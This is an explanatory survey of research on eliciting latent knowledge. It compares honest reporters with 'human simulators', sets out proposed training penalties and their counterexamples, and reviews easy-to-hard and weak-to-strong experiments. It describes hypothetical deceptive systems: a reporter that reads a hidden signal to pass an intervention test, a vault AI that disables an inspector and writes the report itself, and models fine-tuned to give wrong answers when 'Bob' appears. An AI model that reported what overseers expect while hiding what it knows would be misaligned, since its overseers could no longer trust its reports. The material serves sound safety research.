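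Christiano and colleagues still see reasons for hope. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program, a powerful enough computer, and a viewer that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the program's rules through ordinary research might have taken tens of thousands of years. But people could watch themselves on the video and trace which parts of the program produced the picture. Once they found the right correspondence, it might "click into place", and the whole process might take only a few years. If people can reliably recognise the right correspondence, they may be able to define a loss that rewards it.

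They aren't satisfied with this until someone can describe how people would recognise the right translation in any model, at least given unlimited time. A translation that seems obviously right may not be honest. They warn that when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internal activity, a reporter can in effect make up the structure that people are looking for.

In 2021, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. He and his colleagues couldn't say whether ontology identification accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They were optimistic partly because the known counterexamples each defeated a particular strategy, and none clearly captured a fundamental obstacle.

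### Labels that do not depend on an observer

All the labels so far come from a person's understanding of what happened, but trainers can also get some labels by checking what actually happened. Friedl and colleagues note that developers can reward true answers about any variable they can observe. A check can make more variables observable, but it also creates a new dishonest reporter, one that predicts the result of the check.

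| Source of labels | Questions it can answer | A dishonest reporter that could still match |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the outcome | Whether something happened that leaves later evidence | Reports what people will eventually discover |
| Physical inspection | Concrete facts about plans already carried out | Reports what an inspector would conclude |
| Simulated worlds | Anything that a program can compute from the simulation's state | Tells the truth about simulations and repeats human beliefs about reality |
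| Facts planted in a model | Whether the model reports particular beliefs | Reports what someone who had read the planted material would say |
| Code tests | What a program does on particular inputs | Reports whether the program will pass the tests |
| Machine-checked proofs | Statements in a formal language | Tells the truth about formal statements only |

**Waiting.** A jeweller who values the diamond a year later may discover that it is a fake. Suppose people discover 90 out of every 100 hidden thefts within a year, and the trainers label the other 10 "safe". The full-video human simulator disagrees with 90 of these labels and the honest reporter disagrees with 10, but a reporter that predicts what people will have discovered matches them all. The trainers could discard the unsettled cases, but then the honest reporter and the one that predicts discoveries would tie. If the trainers used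 the latter to choose plans, it would approve exactly those thefts that nobody would ever discover.

**Inspection.** Someone can enter the vault, remove any screen from the lens and test the diamond. In the earlier example where 2% of cases were hidden thefts, inspecting 1,000 of 100,000 cases at random would reveal about 20 of the 2,000 thefts. If the trainers kept the observers' labels for the other 99,000 cases, the honest reporter would contradict about 1,980 labels and the full-video human simulator only about 20. Training on the inspected cases alone would favor the honest reporter, which would match every label, while the simulator would still contradict about 20. The trainers would have to select cases unpredictably, or the reporter could learn to tell the truth only in cases that are likely to be inspected.

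Waiting and inspection both require carrying out the plan first, so they can't provide labels for plans that are too dangerous to try. Inspectors can also be fooled or stopped. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the SmartVault incapacitates the person sent to check on it and writes the inspection report itself.

**Simulated worlds.** In a simulation, trainers can read the diamond's location from the computer's memory, even when no camera shows it and no person could have predicted it. They can also try dangerous plans safely. But someone must write a program to find the diamond in the simulation's state, so the labels cover only concepts that people can define there. The simulation also contains only the physical laws its programmers knew about. An attack based on an unknown property of transistors would never occur in it. A reporter could therefore get every label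 right by reasoning thoroughly from the physics people already know. Even if the simulated physics were complete, a reporter that could tell the simulation from the real world could tell the truth in the simulation and report what people would believe in the real world, and the labels would not distinguish it from a truthful one.

**Planted facts.** Researchers can train a model on documents that describe, say, a back door to the vault, and then ask whether the vault has one. They know what the model should believe because they chose the documents. If the documents are false, the honest answer is false too, so this method can test honesty separately from accuracy. However, people already know the planted fact. A model might also store it differently from something it worked out for itself, and could learn to report only planted facts.

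**Code tests.** Running a program and comparing its output with the correct output may expose a bug that every engineer missed. But a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. If a bug affects one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding it. A reporter that predicts the test results will usually call such a program correct, even when the model knows about the bug.

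**Proofs.** A proof checker confirms that every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. If the checker works properly, it accepts a proof only when the statement follows from the axioms, so a model does no harm by learning to imitate it. Proofs are the only source in the table whose check can't diverge from the truth it is supposed to measure. But "the diamond is in the room" is not a formal statement. People could prove that a program meets a written specification, but the proof would not show that the specification described the real vault.

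Trainers could combine all six sources. A dishonest reporter could then keep the loss low only by telling the truth wherever any check was possible and repeating human beliefs everywhere else. This is more complicated than imitating one observer, but the loss would not rule it out.

### Recording who said what

*Scientist AI* is a proposal to separate facts from claims throughout the training data. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, introduced it with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would explain the world without pursuing goals, and people could question its answers step by step to see how it reached them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that training a system to be honest only requires changing the training objective and how the data is processed. *Safety from Honesty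 in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out both changes formally.

*Contextualisation* changes the data by marking each record as either a fact or a *communication act*, meaning that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proven statements count as facts. A false claim by the Flat Earth Society, for example, becomes the true record that its website made the claim in 2025.

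In the SmartVault, a label would record that a certain person watched the footage and wrote "the diamond is there". This record is true even if the diamond is gone. An honest model can predict it by assuming that the diamond is gone and that labellers miss this kind of faked footage. The model no longer has to give the labeller's answer as its own, so training doesn't penalise it for being honest when labellers make systematic errors.

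LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* changes the objective so that the model learns how probable it is that a statement is true, whereas a language model at first learns which words follow a piece of text. Most of these statements are latent (unobserved) variables, so Bengio and colleagues add an *Explainer*, a model that proposes such statements that could account for a record. If the record is that somebody claimed *X*, the proposals must include "*X* is true". The main system gives each proposal a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the proposals explain the data.

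A small calculation shows why this could favour facts over imitation. Suppose three people visit the vault separately and all report that the diamond is gone. Each is right 90% of the time, and the chance of a theft was 50% before they reported. A model that treats the reports as unrelated gives this agreement a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. A model that treats all three reports as depending on the diamond's location gives it ½ × 0.9<sup>3</sup> + ½ × 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 36.5%, which is nearly three times as high. The second model also gives a 99.9% probability that the diamond is gone.

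The same reasoning can fail if all three people watched the same footage, because what the camera showed then explains their agreement better than the diamond's actual location does. A model could learn that "the diamond is in the room" means the camera shows it there, and still predict the reports well. This model would be another case of the full-video human simulator, produced by learning the wrong meaning for the sentence.

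Bengio and colleagues reply that the meaning of a statement depends on everything it helps to explain, including measurements, translations, contradictions and claims from many sources. A mistaken meaning might fit some of these, but it would need extra complications to fit them all. This is a good answer where the data includes inspections that contradict the footage, but it is much weaker for questions nobody has checked, where the two meanings may explain the data equally well.

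### What the guarantee assumes about the data

Bengio and colleagues define honesty through Bayes' rule. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the probabilities the system starts with and *D*<sub>*n*</sub> the *n* records in its dataset. The honest probability of *y*, given that *x* is true, is

*P*<sub>*n*</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *P*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*, *D*<sub>*n*</sub>).

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only minimum is at these probabilities. Such an objective would distinguish an honest system from a dishonest one without any labels for latent variables, because the starting probabilities and the data already determine the answer to every question. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues about perfect feedback would not apply, since a dishonest system could not also reach the minimum. But Bengio and colleagues do not give a complete method for meeting this requirement.

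Their case for honest and accurate answers depends on the following assumptions about the data.

1. The system trains only on contextualised records.
2. Every record is true as written. A record of a claim can be true when the claim is false, but a record marked as a fact has to be correct.
3. The data is informative. As it grows, it has to reveal as much about the world's causal structure as all possible observations would. In symbols, I(*D*<sub>*n*</sub>; *W*) approaches I(*O*; *W*), where *W* is the causal model and *O* is everything that people could observe or deduce from observations.
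4. The causal mechanisms behind future events also operated in the past, so that the data can contain evidence about them.
5. Nobody has selected the data to make the trained system cause a particular outcome. The analysis excludes attacks of this kind.
6. The data is large and varied enough to give statements their intended meanings, and explanations that use facts fit it better than explanations that use only claims.

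The second assumption is strict because later evidence can't correct a false statement that has been marked as a fact. Suppose the camera records a diamond after a hidden theft, so "the camera showed a diamond" is true but "the diamond was there" is false. If the process that prepares the data marks the false statement as a fact, the honest probability of that statement is 100% by definition. Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualisation may make rare errors, and they recommend data quality checks and more cautious answers.

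Two other assumptions do not concern the data. The range of causal models that the system considers must include a correct one, and training must bring the system's answers close to *P*<sub>*n*</sub> on nearly all the questions that people will ask once it is in use. The paper's result about confident errors depends mostly on the second assumption. If a confident error means giving a statement a probability above 95% when its honest probability is below 90%, every such error is a gap of more than 5 percentage points. If gaps that large become vanishingly rare, so do confident errors. The proof is correct, but it assumes that training finds the honest answers to new questions, which is most of what solving ELK requires.

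Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even if a system met every condition, its internal activity might contain conclusions that never appear in its answers, and they describe the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as only partly resolved. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts this limitation but argues that people could trust such a system when it expresses high confidence.

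Bengio and colleagues make a separate argument for safety, which is that dangerous systems are rare. In their example, a system that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause them severe harm. If 1% of possible systems would make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one system in 10<sup>20,000</sup> would make all 10,000. This figure is only an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. It does assume that training will not make dangerous systems much more common than they were at the start, because, they argue, nothing in training rewards a system for the effects of its answers. But if the replies look safe to people, a human simulator would make all 10,000 mistakes just by following the single rule of answering as people would, even without a reward for causing harm.

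## If honest and dishonest reporters fit the data equally well, which will training find?

Better labels can rule out many dishonest reporters, but some will still match every label. Which reporter is found then depends on the inductive bias of training. There are reasonable arguments that this bias favours honesty, and others that it favours imitation. Researchers have proposed penalties to make training favour honesty. All of these penalties have counterexamples, but the counterexample to penalising computing time is the weakest.

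### Why honesty might be simpler

The predictor has already computed what happened in the vault, so an honest reporter only has to put this into words, while a human simulator has to compute from the footage what a person would conclude. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) discusses the hope that this difference makes honesty the natural solution. Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of optimistic machine-learning researchers expected something like this, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical.

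Christiano and colleagues give a more specific reason. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole Bayes net, including every concept and the relationships between them, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's variables. If a person has 1,000 concepts and each is linked to 20 others, the simulator has to store 10,000 links and the translator 1,000 definitions. The gap may be wider if the reporter answers only one question, because the translator then needs only a few definitions. The simulator may still need most of the net, since almost anything could be evidence about the diamond.

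Trainers could add to this advantage by penalising complexity. The reporter's training objective would become

total loss = *L*<sub>answers</sub> + *κ* × *R*,

where *R* measures the reporter's complexity and *κ* sets how much it counts. One simple measure is the sum of the squares of the reporter's adjustable numbers. If two reporters have the same answer loss, the one with the lower *R* has the lower total, however small *κ* is. The other penalties below work in the same way, with a different *R*.

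### Why imitation might be simpler

The definitions could be very long. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. The answer is easy to translate if the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, but the translation could get longer if it uses molecules, atoms or fields. A person's Bayes net stays the same size in each case, so for a large enough predictor, imitation is simpler even if the reporter answers only one question. They admit that this example isn't realistic, but they think other mismatches between concepts could have the same effect.

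In their Game of Life example, people recognise an object by its cell count and the way it moves. They can describe these features briefly even if the object is large. The direct translator has to store the object's exact pattern of cells, which takes at most 9 bits for a 3 × 3 square but up to 10,000 bits for a 100 × 100 square.

Imitation is simpler still if the predictor already contains a model of people. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano supposes, for illustration, that the model's knowledge of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. An honest output would take another 10,000 bits, because it needs rules for turning this knowledge into language. An output that predicts human answers would take only 1,000 more, because it just has to point to the part of the model that represents what people will write.

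Christiano suggests a way to offset the extra bits that the honest output needs. Training would set up both outputs first and fill in the model's knowledge of people afterwards, on the condition that the two outputs agree on questions that people answer correctly. The honest output already contains the rules of language, so this condition rules out nearly every possible model of people. If only one in 2<sup>10,000</sup> meets it, the condition saves 10,000 bits. The two outputs then take 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 bits, the same as imitation alone. At best, this removes imitation's advantage, and Christiano would rely on more careful labels to favour honesty. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that came out of work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the scheme and ways to patch some of them.

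Keeping facts about people out of the predictor wouldn't solve the problem either. Christiano argues in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that a reporter can build its own model of how people see the world, then use it to infer which situation, in human terms, would have produced the predicted footage. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* points out that the training answers alone contain enough information to infer how people see the world.

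Having AI helpers collect increasingly ingenious observations might make imitation more complicated, since the imitating reporter would have to account for all of them. But Christiano suspects that a reporter could find a simple way to summarise what the helpers do, in which case honesty would gain only a modest, fixed advantage. He also says that his argument that imitation is simpler feels shaky. It compares the lengths of two programs that nobody has written, so it is weak evidence about what gradient descent will find. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he argues that experiments could teach researchers a lot about the question.

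### A dishonest reporter need not imitate anyone

A reporter can fail in the same way as a "human simulator" just by working out answers from the footage and the actions, ignoring everything else the predictor has computed. It answers easy questions correctly but gets hard ones wrong because it lacks the necessary information. This can happen even if its reasoning is quite unlike a person's and, despite what the name suggests, it has no tendency to tell people what they expect to hear.

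So it isn't enough to train a reporter to aim for the truth. It also has to get its answers from the predictor.

Penalties based on signs of human reasoning can miss a dishonest reporter. Some entrants in the 2022 contest proposed penalising a reporter if another model could use its internal activity to predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter could contain a model of people scrambled so that it is useless for any other purpose. A reporter that reasons in its own way could avoid the penalty without this scrambling.

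A reporter that reasons for itself can also draw better conclusions from the footage than most people would, like the patient observer who checks all hundred flaws in the camera's software. But good inference can take a lot of computation, which may give the honest reporter an advantage.

### Can hard questions make dishonesty too slow?

Suppose the trainers penalise the time a reporter takes to answer. The direct translator might only have to look up the diamond's location in the predictor, while the human simulator has to run inference on a whole Bayes net.

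As with complexity, the translator could lose this advantage as the predictor grows. If the predictor has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, answering almost any question might mean consulting a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if each one takes very little. The simulator would eventually be faster if its work stayed the same.

However, the simulator's work may not stay the same. It has to infer from the footage what caused it, which can be much harder than predicting the footage from its causes. The direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that this benefit might grow with the predictor. This is a second way difficult tasks could favour honesty. Here a dishonest reporter can be just as accurate but takes longer, whereas in the question-and-answer bottleneck it makes the predictions less accurate.

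Suppose a row of switches behind the vault's wall controls a pattern of lights that the camera can see. Each combination of switch positions produces a different pattern, and the only way to work out the positions from the lights is to try combinations until one fits. The planned actions set the switches through a mechanism that the predictor can model but people don't understand, so the predictor computes the switch positions first, then the lights.

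Now someone asks whether a particular switch is on. Suppose the direct translator needs a billion steps to find the answer in a very large predictor. The human simulator needs 1,000 steps to test each combination, and on average it must test half of them.

| Switches | Combinations tested on average | Simulator's steps | Translator's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 500 thousand | 1 billion |
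| 20 | 524,288 | 500 million | 1 billion |
| 30 | 537 million | 540 billion | 1 billion |
| 40 | 550 billion | 550 trillion | 1 billion |

The simulator is faster with 20 switches and far slower with 30. If a larger predictor made translation a thousand times slower, the trainers could make up for it by adding ten switches, because each added switch doubles the search.

For this to favour honesty in general, several conditions have to hold.

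1. The training data must contain questions that require hard inference. Otherwise the simulator's work stays small and a large enough predictor makes translation slower.
2. The predictor must already have the answer. With the encrypted message mentioned earlier, for example, the translator would probably have nothing to look up.
3. The labels must be right even though the inference is hard. Someone could open the wall and look at the switches, for example. Christiano and colleagues recommend cases that demand as much computation as possible from a dishonest reporter but are easy for anyone who knows what really happened.
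4. The penalty must reflect the time a reporter actually needs. If the network does the same amount of computation for every answer, the reporter saves nothing by finding a quicker method.
5. No dishonest shortcut can save as much time as direct translation.

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. In the example, a reporter could look up the switches in the predictor and still answer questions about the diamond by simulating a person. This reporter would avoid the long search but be just as dishonest about the diamond. The trainers would need hard questions about everything they care about, and even then a reporter might look up answers only when the inference was hard.

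Christiano and colleagues leave the matter open. Their counterexample is that the inference needed in training may be fairly easy, in which case a large predictor again makes translation slower. They doubt that the simulator has to solve arbitrarily hard problems to match every label, but they can't rule out a clever dataset on which the direct translator has a large enough advantage. They see much more hope of overcoming this counterexample than the ones before it. The argument still needs a way to produce suitable questions for predictors of any size. Until someone finds one, the argument gives a good reason to include hard inference problems in the training data, but it doesn't show that they would be enough.

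### Penalising reporters that read the predictor's last steps

The predictor computes the footage last. A full-video human simulator needs this footage, while the direct translator can read the diamond's location as soon as the predictor has computed it. Trainers could therefore penalise a reporter according to how much computation the predictor needed to produce what the reporter reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

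Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events in order. A thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera at minute 10 and takes the diamond at minute 30, and the screen rips at minute 50. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has reached minute 30, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor reaches minute 50, because its answer depends on whether people will notice the theft.

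Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that is faster than both. It reports that the diamond is safe as soon as it can show that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. If the thief's screen were certain never to rip, this reporter could answer at minute 10, before the theft happened. If people's beliefs during training are always right, this shortcut never gives a wrong answer in training, and it sometimes saves time.

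Several entrants in the 2022 contest tried instead to limit what the reporter reads. For example, the reporter could read only a small, fixed set of the predictor's internal values for each question. But the Alignment Research Center points out that a predictor might keep a list of statements in some internal language, and where it stores a fact could depend on which other facts it noticed first. An honest reporter limited to fixed places might then be unable to answer.

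Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, among others, proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it would contain enough to answer questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. The Center's counterexample is a compressor that computes what a person would believe and stores only that. This discards everything that has no meaning for people, so the result can be more compact than any summary an honest reporter could use. However, the simplest version would have to list every possible world, and the Center isn't sure a practical version exists.

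### Penalising reporters that work with any predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in another predictor. The human simulator needs only the starting footage, the actions and the predicted footage, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. To favour the translator, trainers could penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. They could estimate the penalty by searching for a simpler predictor that gives equally plausible answers with the same reporter.

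A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor. It simulates a person if the predictor matches the description, and otherwise gives nonsense. If imitation takes 5,000 bits, the description takes 2,000, and an honest reporter takes 10,000, this dishonest reporter is still shorter, at about 7,000 bits.

The trick works only if the predictor is easy to describe. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor can be enormous and still have a short description, such as a simulation in which every atom obeys the same few laws. They think the penalty has significant promise when the predictor is much more complex than the reporter, which they consider the typical case. So the penalty may still be useful with real networks, even though it fails in the worst case.

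### Looking for unnatural patterns across answers

Consistency checks across different situations can detect statistical traces of human inference. In the earlier example of repeated memory reads, the predictor treated tampering (a 49% chance) and a successful defence (1%) as independent, so the direct translator reports both in about 0.5% of cases.

A person who sees the diamond in place, which happens about half the time, thinks each is as likely as not but both together are very unlikely, because either one would explain the footage. Averaged over all cases, the full-video human simulator therefore reports about a 25% chance of each. If they were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time, but according to the simulator's answers, both happen only about 0.25% of the time. This negative correlation comes from the person's reasoning, not from anything in the vault, so the trainers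 could penalise it.

To avoid the penalty, a reporter could find such correlations in its own answers and adjust the answers to cancel them. It would first need to know where people's expectations about the footage are wrong and in which direction. Running the full predictor on many other inputs would reveal this, but could take more computation than direct translation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if the predictor is a trillion times the size of a person's Bayes net, a model only twice the size of that net might reveal many of the person's errors with little computation. Whether such a model exists depends on the subject, so checks of this kind might still make dishonesty slower than honesty in some cases, which would strengthen the argument from computing time.

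### Continuity, interventions and gradual training

Sam Marks won a prize in the 2022 contest for proposing that the reporter should be continuous. Trainers could penalise large changes in its answers when the predictor's internal state has changed only slightly. In a hypothetical series of robberies, the thief puts up a fake screen more quickly each time, until in the tenth robbery it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and the direct translator gives almost the same answers about them. The human simulator reports the theft in the ninth but says in the tenth that the diamond is safe.

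The Alignment Research Center objects that a small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano had considered a similar condition and found it appealing, but couldn't see how to make it work.

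Abram Demski's proposal tests whether the reporter's answers correspond to causes in the predictor. The trainers choose a different answer to a question, such as "the door is open" instead of "the door is closed". They find the smallest change to the predictor's state that produces the new answer, rerun the later steps, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. If the reporter reads the door's position from the right part of the predictor's state, its other answers should reflect the consequences of an open door.

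A dishonest reporter could set aside one part of the predictor's state as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. When somebody has changed the signal, the reporter treats the change as an instruction, such as "pretend that the door is open", and simulates a person who imagines an open door. Changing the signal might take a smaller alteration than changing the predictor's picture of the door. The test would then select the change to the signal, and all the answers would seem sensible.

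Other entrants, including Derek Shiller and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, proposed training a sequence of reporters alongside increasingly powerful predictors and penalising the difference between each reporter and the next. Direct translation may be simplest for the first predictor, which is very simple. If each later predictor differs only slightly from the one before, updating the honest reporter may always be a smaller change than replacing it with a human simulator. For example, if each update takes 100 bits and switching to a simulator takes 5,000, training would favour the update every time, even if the honest reporter eventually became much longer than the simulator.

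This could fail if a predictor develops a new way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, it might first track moving objects and later also track single cells. Even if it gives the new method very little weight at first, the honest reporter needs a new set of definitions to translate it. If these take 20,000 bits, imitating people is simpler for the new method. The Center expects training to produce a reporter that is honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates people for the rest. Such a reporter would be hard to detect, because its honesty about a fact would depend on how the predictor represented that fact, which people can't see.

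### Using several reporters at once

In practice, trainers need only one reporter that detects the problem. Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as a problem if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that simulates people should miss tampering that people would miss, so an unexpected warning is probably worth taking seriously even if most reporters disagree. This reasoning fails if the trainers reward reporters for disagreeing or raising alarms, and it doesn't help if every training method produces a human simulator.

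### Consistent answers about the wrong things

Even if one of these methods produces a reporter that takes its answers from the predictor, the reporter's words might still refer to the wrong things.

In logic, an *interpretation* assigns meanings to words. Training searches for an interpretation that matches words to parts of the predictor's internal state and makes people's answers true, but many interpretations can do this. In easy cases, the diamond is in the room when the camera shows it, a scale registers its weight and the alarm is silent. "The diamond is in the room" could therefore refer to the predictor's representation of any of these four facts.

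Consistency checks remove some of these interpretations but can't be relied on to leave only the right one. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. In the extreme case, a reporter could compute what a person would say and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes that answer true. The reporter could even be described as translating, and its answers would be consistent, but they would contain nothing the predictor had learned.

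To avoid this, training has to account for how the predictor works. The trainers could use labels from specialists who study the insides of neural networks, or follow each concept from the point in training where it first appears. The specialists would sometimes be wrong, and a reporter could learn to copy their mistakes too.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. The direct translator's answers might follow this pattern because the predictor has one internal value for each time, and the two values are strongly connected. The human simulator's answers would follow it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent. Training could favour reporters whose consistency has a simpler explanation,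 or whose consistency is explained by the predictor rather than the reporter. But Christiano and colleagues could not say exactly what should count as an explanation, so they had no definite penalty to test.

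## What happens when models trained on easy or flawed labels face harder questions?

Language models often answer hard questions well even if their training labels cover only easy questions or contain mistakes. But they also copy some of the mistakes, and their answers can follow a pattern that is more noticeable than the truth. Researchers have tested this almost entirely on questions with known answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about questions whose answers nobody can check.

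How much an experiment reveals about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) depends on three things. The first is whether the model knows the right answer, because if it doesn't, a wrong answer may just reflect ignorance. The second is whether the training labels are right where people would be wrong. If they are, a correct answer may come from the labels and not from any tendency towards honesty. The third is whether the test questions are too hard for people in general or only for whoever supplied the labels.

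Most of the experiments follow one of two designs. As *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) explains, easy-to-hard experiments use no labels for the hard questions, while weak-to-strong experiments use labels that may be unreliable.

### Correct labels for easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, came close to directly testing the baseline strategy. They mostly used Llama-2-70b, a model trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant. In the simplest version, they put eight or ten easy questions with correct answers into the model's input, then asked it a hard question. In other versions, they used 160 examples to train a probe or to train the model itself further (*fine-tuning*).

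The questions covered school and college science, trivia that requires several facts, and mathematical word problems. Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

share recovered = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none),

where every accuracy is for hard test questions. If the model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the share recovered is 80%. In their experiments, it was usually between 70% and 100%.

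The share recovered fell when the gap in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74%, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy examples were better training data than hard ones when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, although these errors were artificial and not the kind people tend to make.

Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics, so it must have learned the physics earlier. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the model to answer from an internal representation of truth that works the same way at every level of difficulty. But the model might have learned to answer as a textbook would. The test can't distinguish these explanations because people had reliably answered every question in it. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the model had seen some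 of the test questions before.

Even a share of 100% shows only that easy examples work as well as hard ones, and the model may still not report everything it knows.

### Labels from a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human labeller with a small language model. They first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, then used its answers to new questions as labels for a much larger model. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels. The small model is the *supervisor*, the large one is the *student*, and the measure of success is

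gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − supervisor).

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with entirely correct labels.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 standard language tasks, when the supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap when trained by the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when trained by supervisors close to their own size.

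The worst results came from *reward modelling*, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. The task matters because developers use reward models to train chatbots, but it is weaker evidence about ELK than the other two tasks because its correct labels are themselves human judgments.

Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks by adding a loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the largest student and the weakest supervisor, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added loss helped little or did harm on some tasks and when the two models were close in size.

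A student model can become more accurate than the teacher that supplies all its labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%, and looks for the explanation in knowledge that one model has and the other lacks. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that this can happen in a simple mathematical model. The student learns the easy features of the task from its teacher and uses its own earlier training to learn harder features that the teacher can't capture. Similarly, a labeller who recognises only crude fake diamonds might still teach a model that the task is to spot fakes.

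### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

In theory, training on learnable label errors pushes a student model to imitate its supervisor. Burns and colleagues tested for imitation by measuring how often the two models gave the same answer. The agreement rate was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time. Even if the student accepts every correct label, it must repeat the supervisor's mistakes in at least 10% of cases, which is a third of all the mistakes.

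Students also copied their supervisors more as training went on. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have increased the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly.

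Burns and colleagues also found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. This is the opposite of Yudkowsky's worry that better models will find more patterns in label errors. But the supervisors were small language models, and the students' earlier training had not taught them to predict such models' mistakes. Most of that training was on text written by people, so a powerful model could be much better at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic.

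One of their experiments resembles ELK on a small scale. On a group of language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original student's internal activity. After the student was fine-tuned on the supervisor's flawed labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers. The fine-tuning had made correct answers easier to read from inside the model, even when the model didn't output them. However, the probe still needed correct labels to find them.

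Later work has mostly confirmed these results and clarified when imitation happens. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes, from theory and experiments, that too much training leads a strong model to overfit its supervisor's labels. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue that a strong model can correct certain mistakes of its supervisor no matter how closely it fits the labels, depending on how the two models represent the task internally.

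*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports more pessimistic results. In its mathematical framework, training on weak labels doesn't lead to the correct answers even as the amount of data grows, and in its experiments GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. *Trust Functions* (June 2026) describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones. It proposes learning which labels to trust, partly because confidently wrong labels do much more damage when the test questions differ from the training questions.

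There is less evidence about human mistakes. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cite a 2025 finding that fine-tuning on people's mistaken answers can make a language model less accurate. They also cite evidence that training on human ratings can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In both cases, the model's answers moved towards what people believe, as the theory predicts.

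### Models that make mistakes on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that knew the right answer but sometimes gave a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. The labels were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and followed a mistaken rule when "Bob" appeared. Under Bob's rules, for example, the largest city in a region counted as its capital, and a sum counted as correct if its first digit was one too high.

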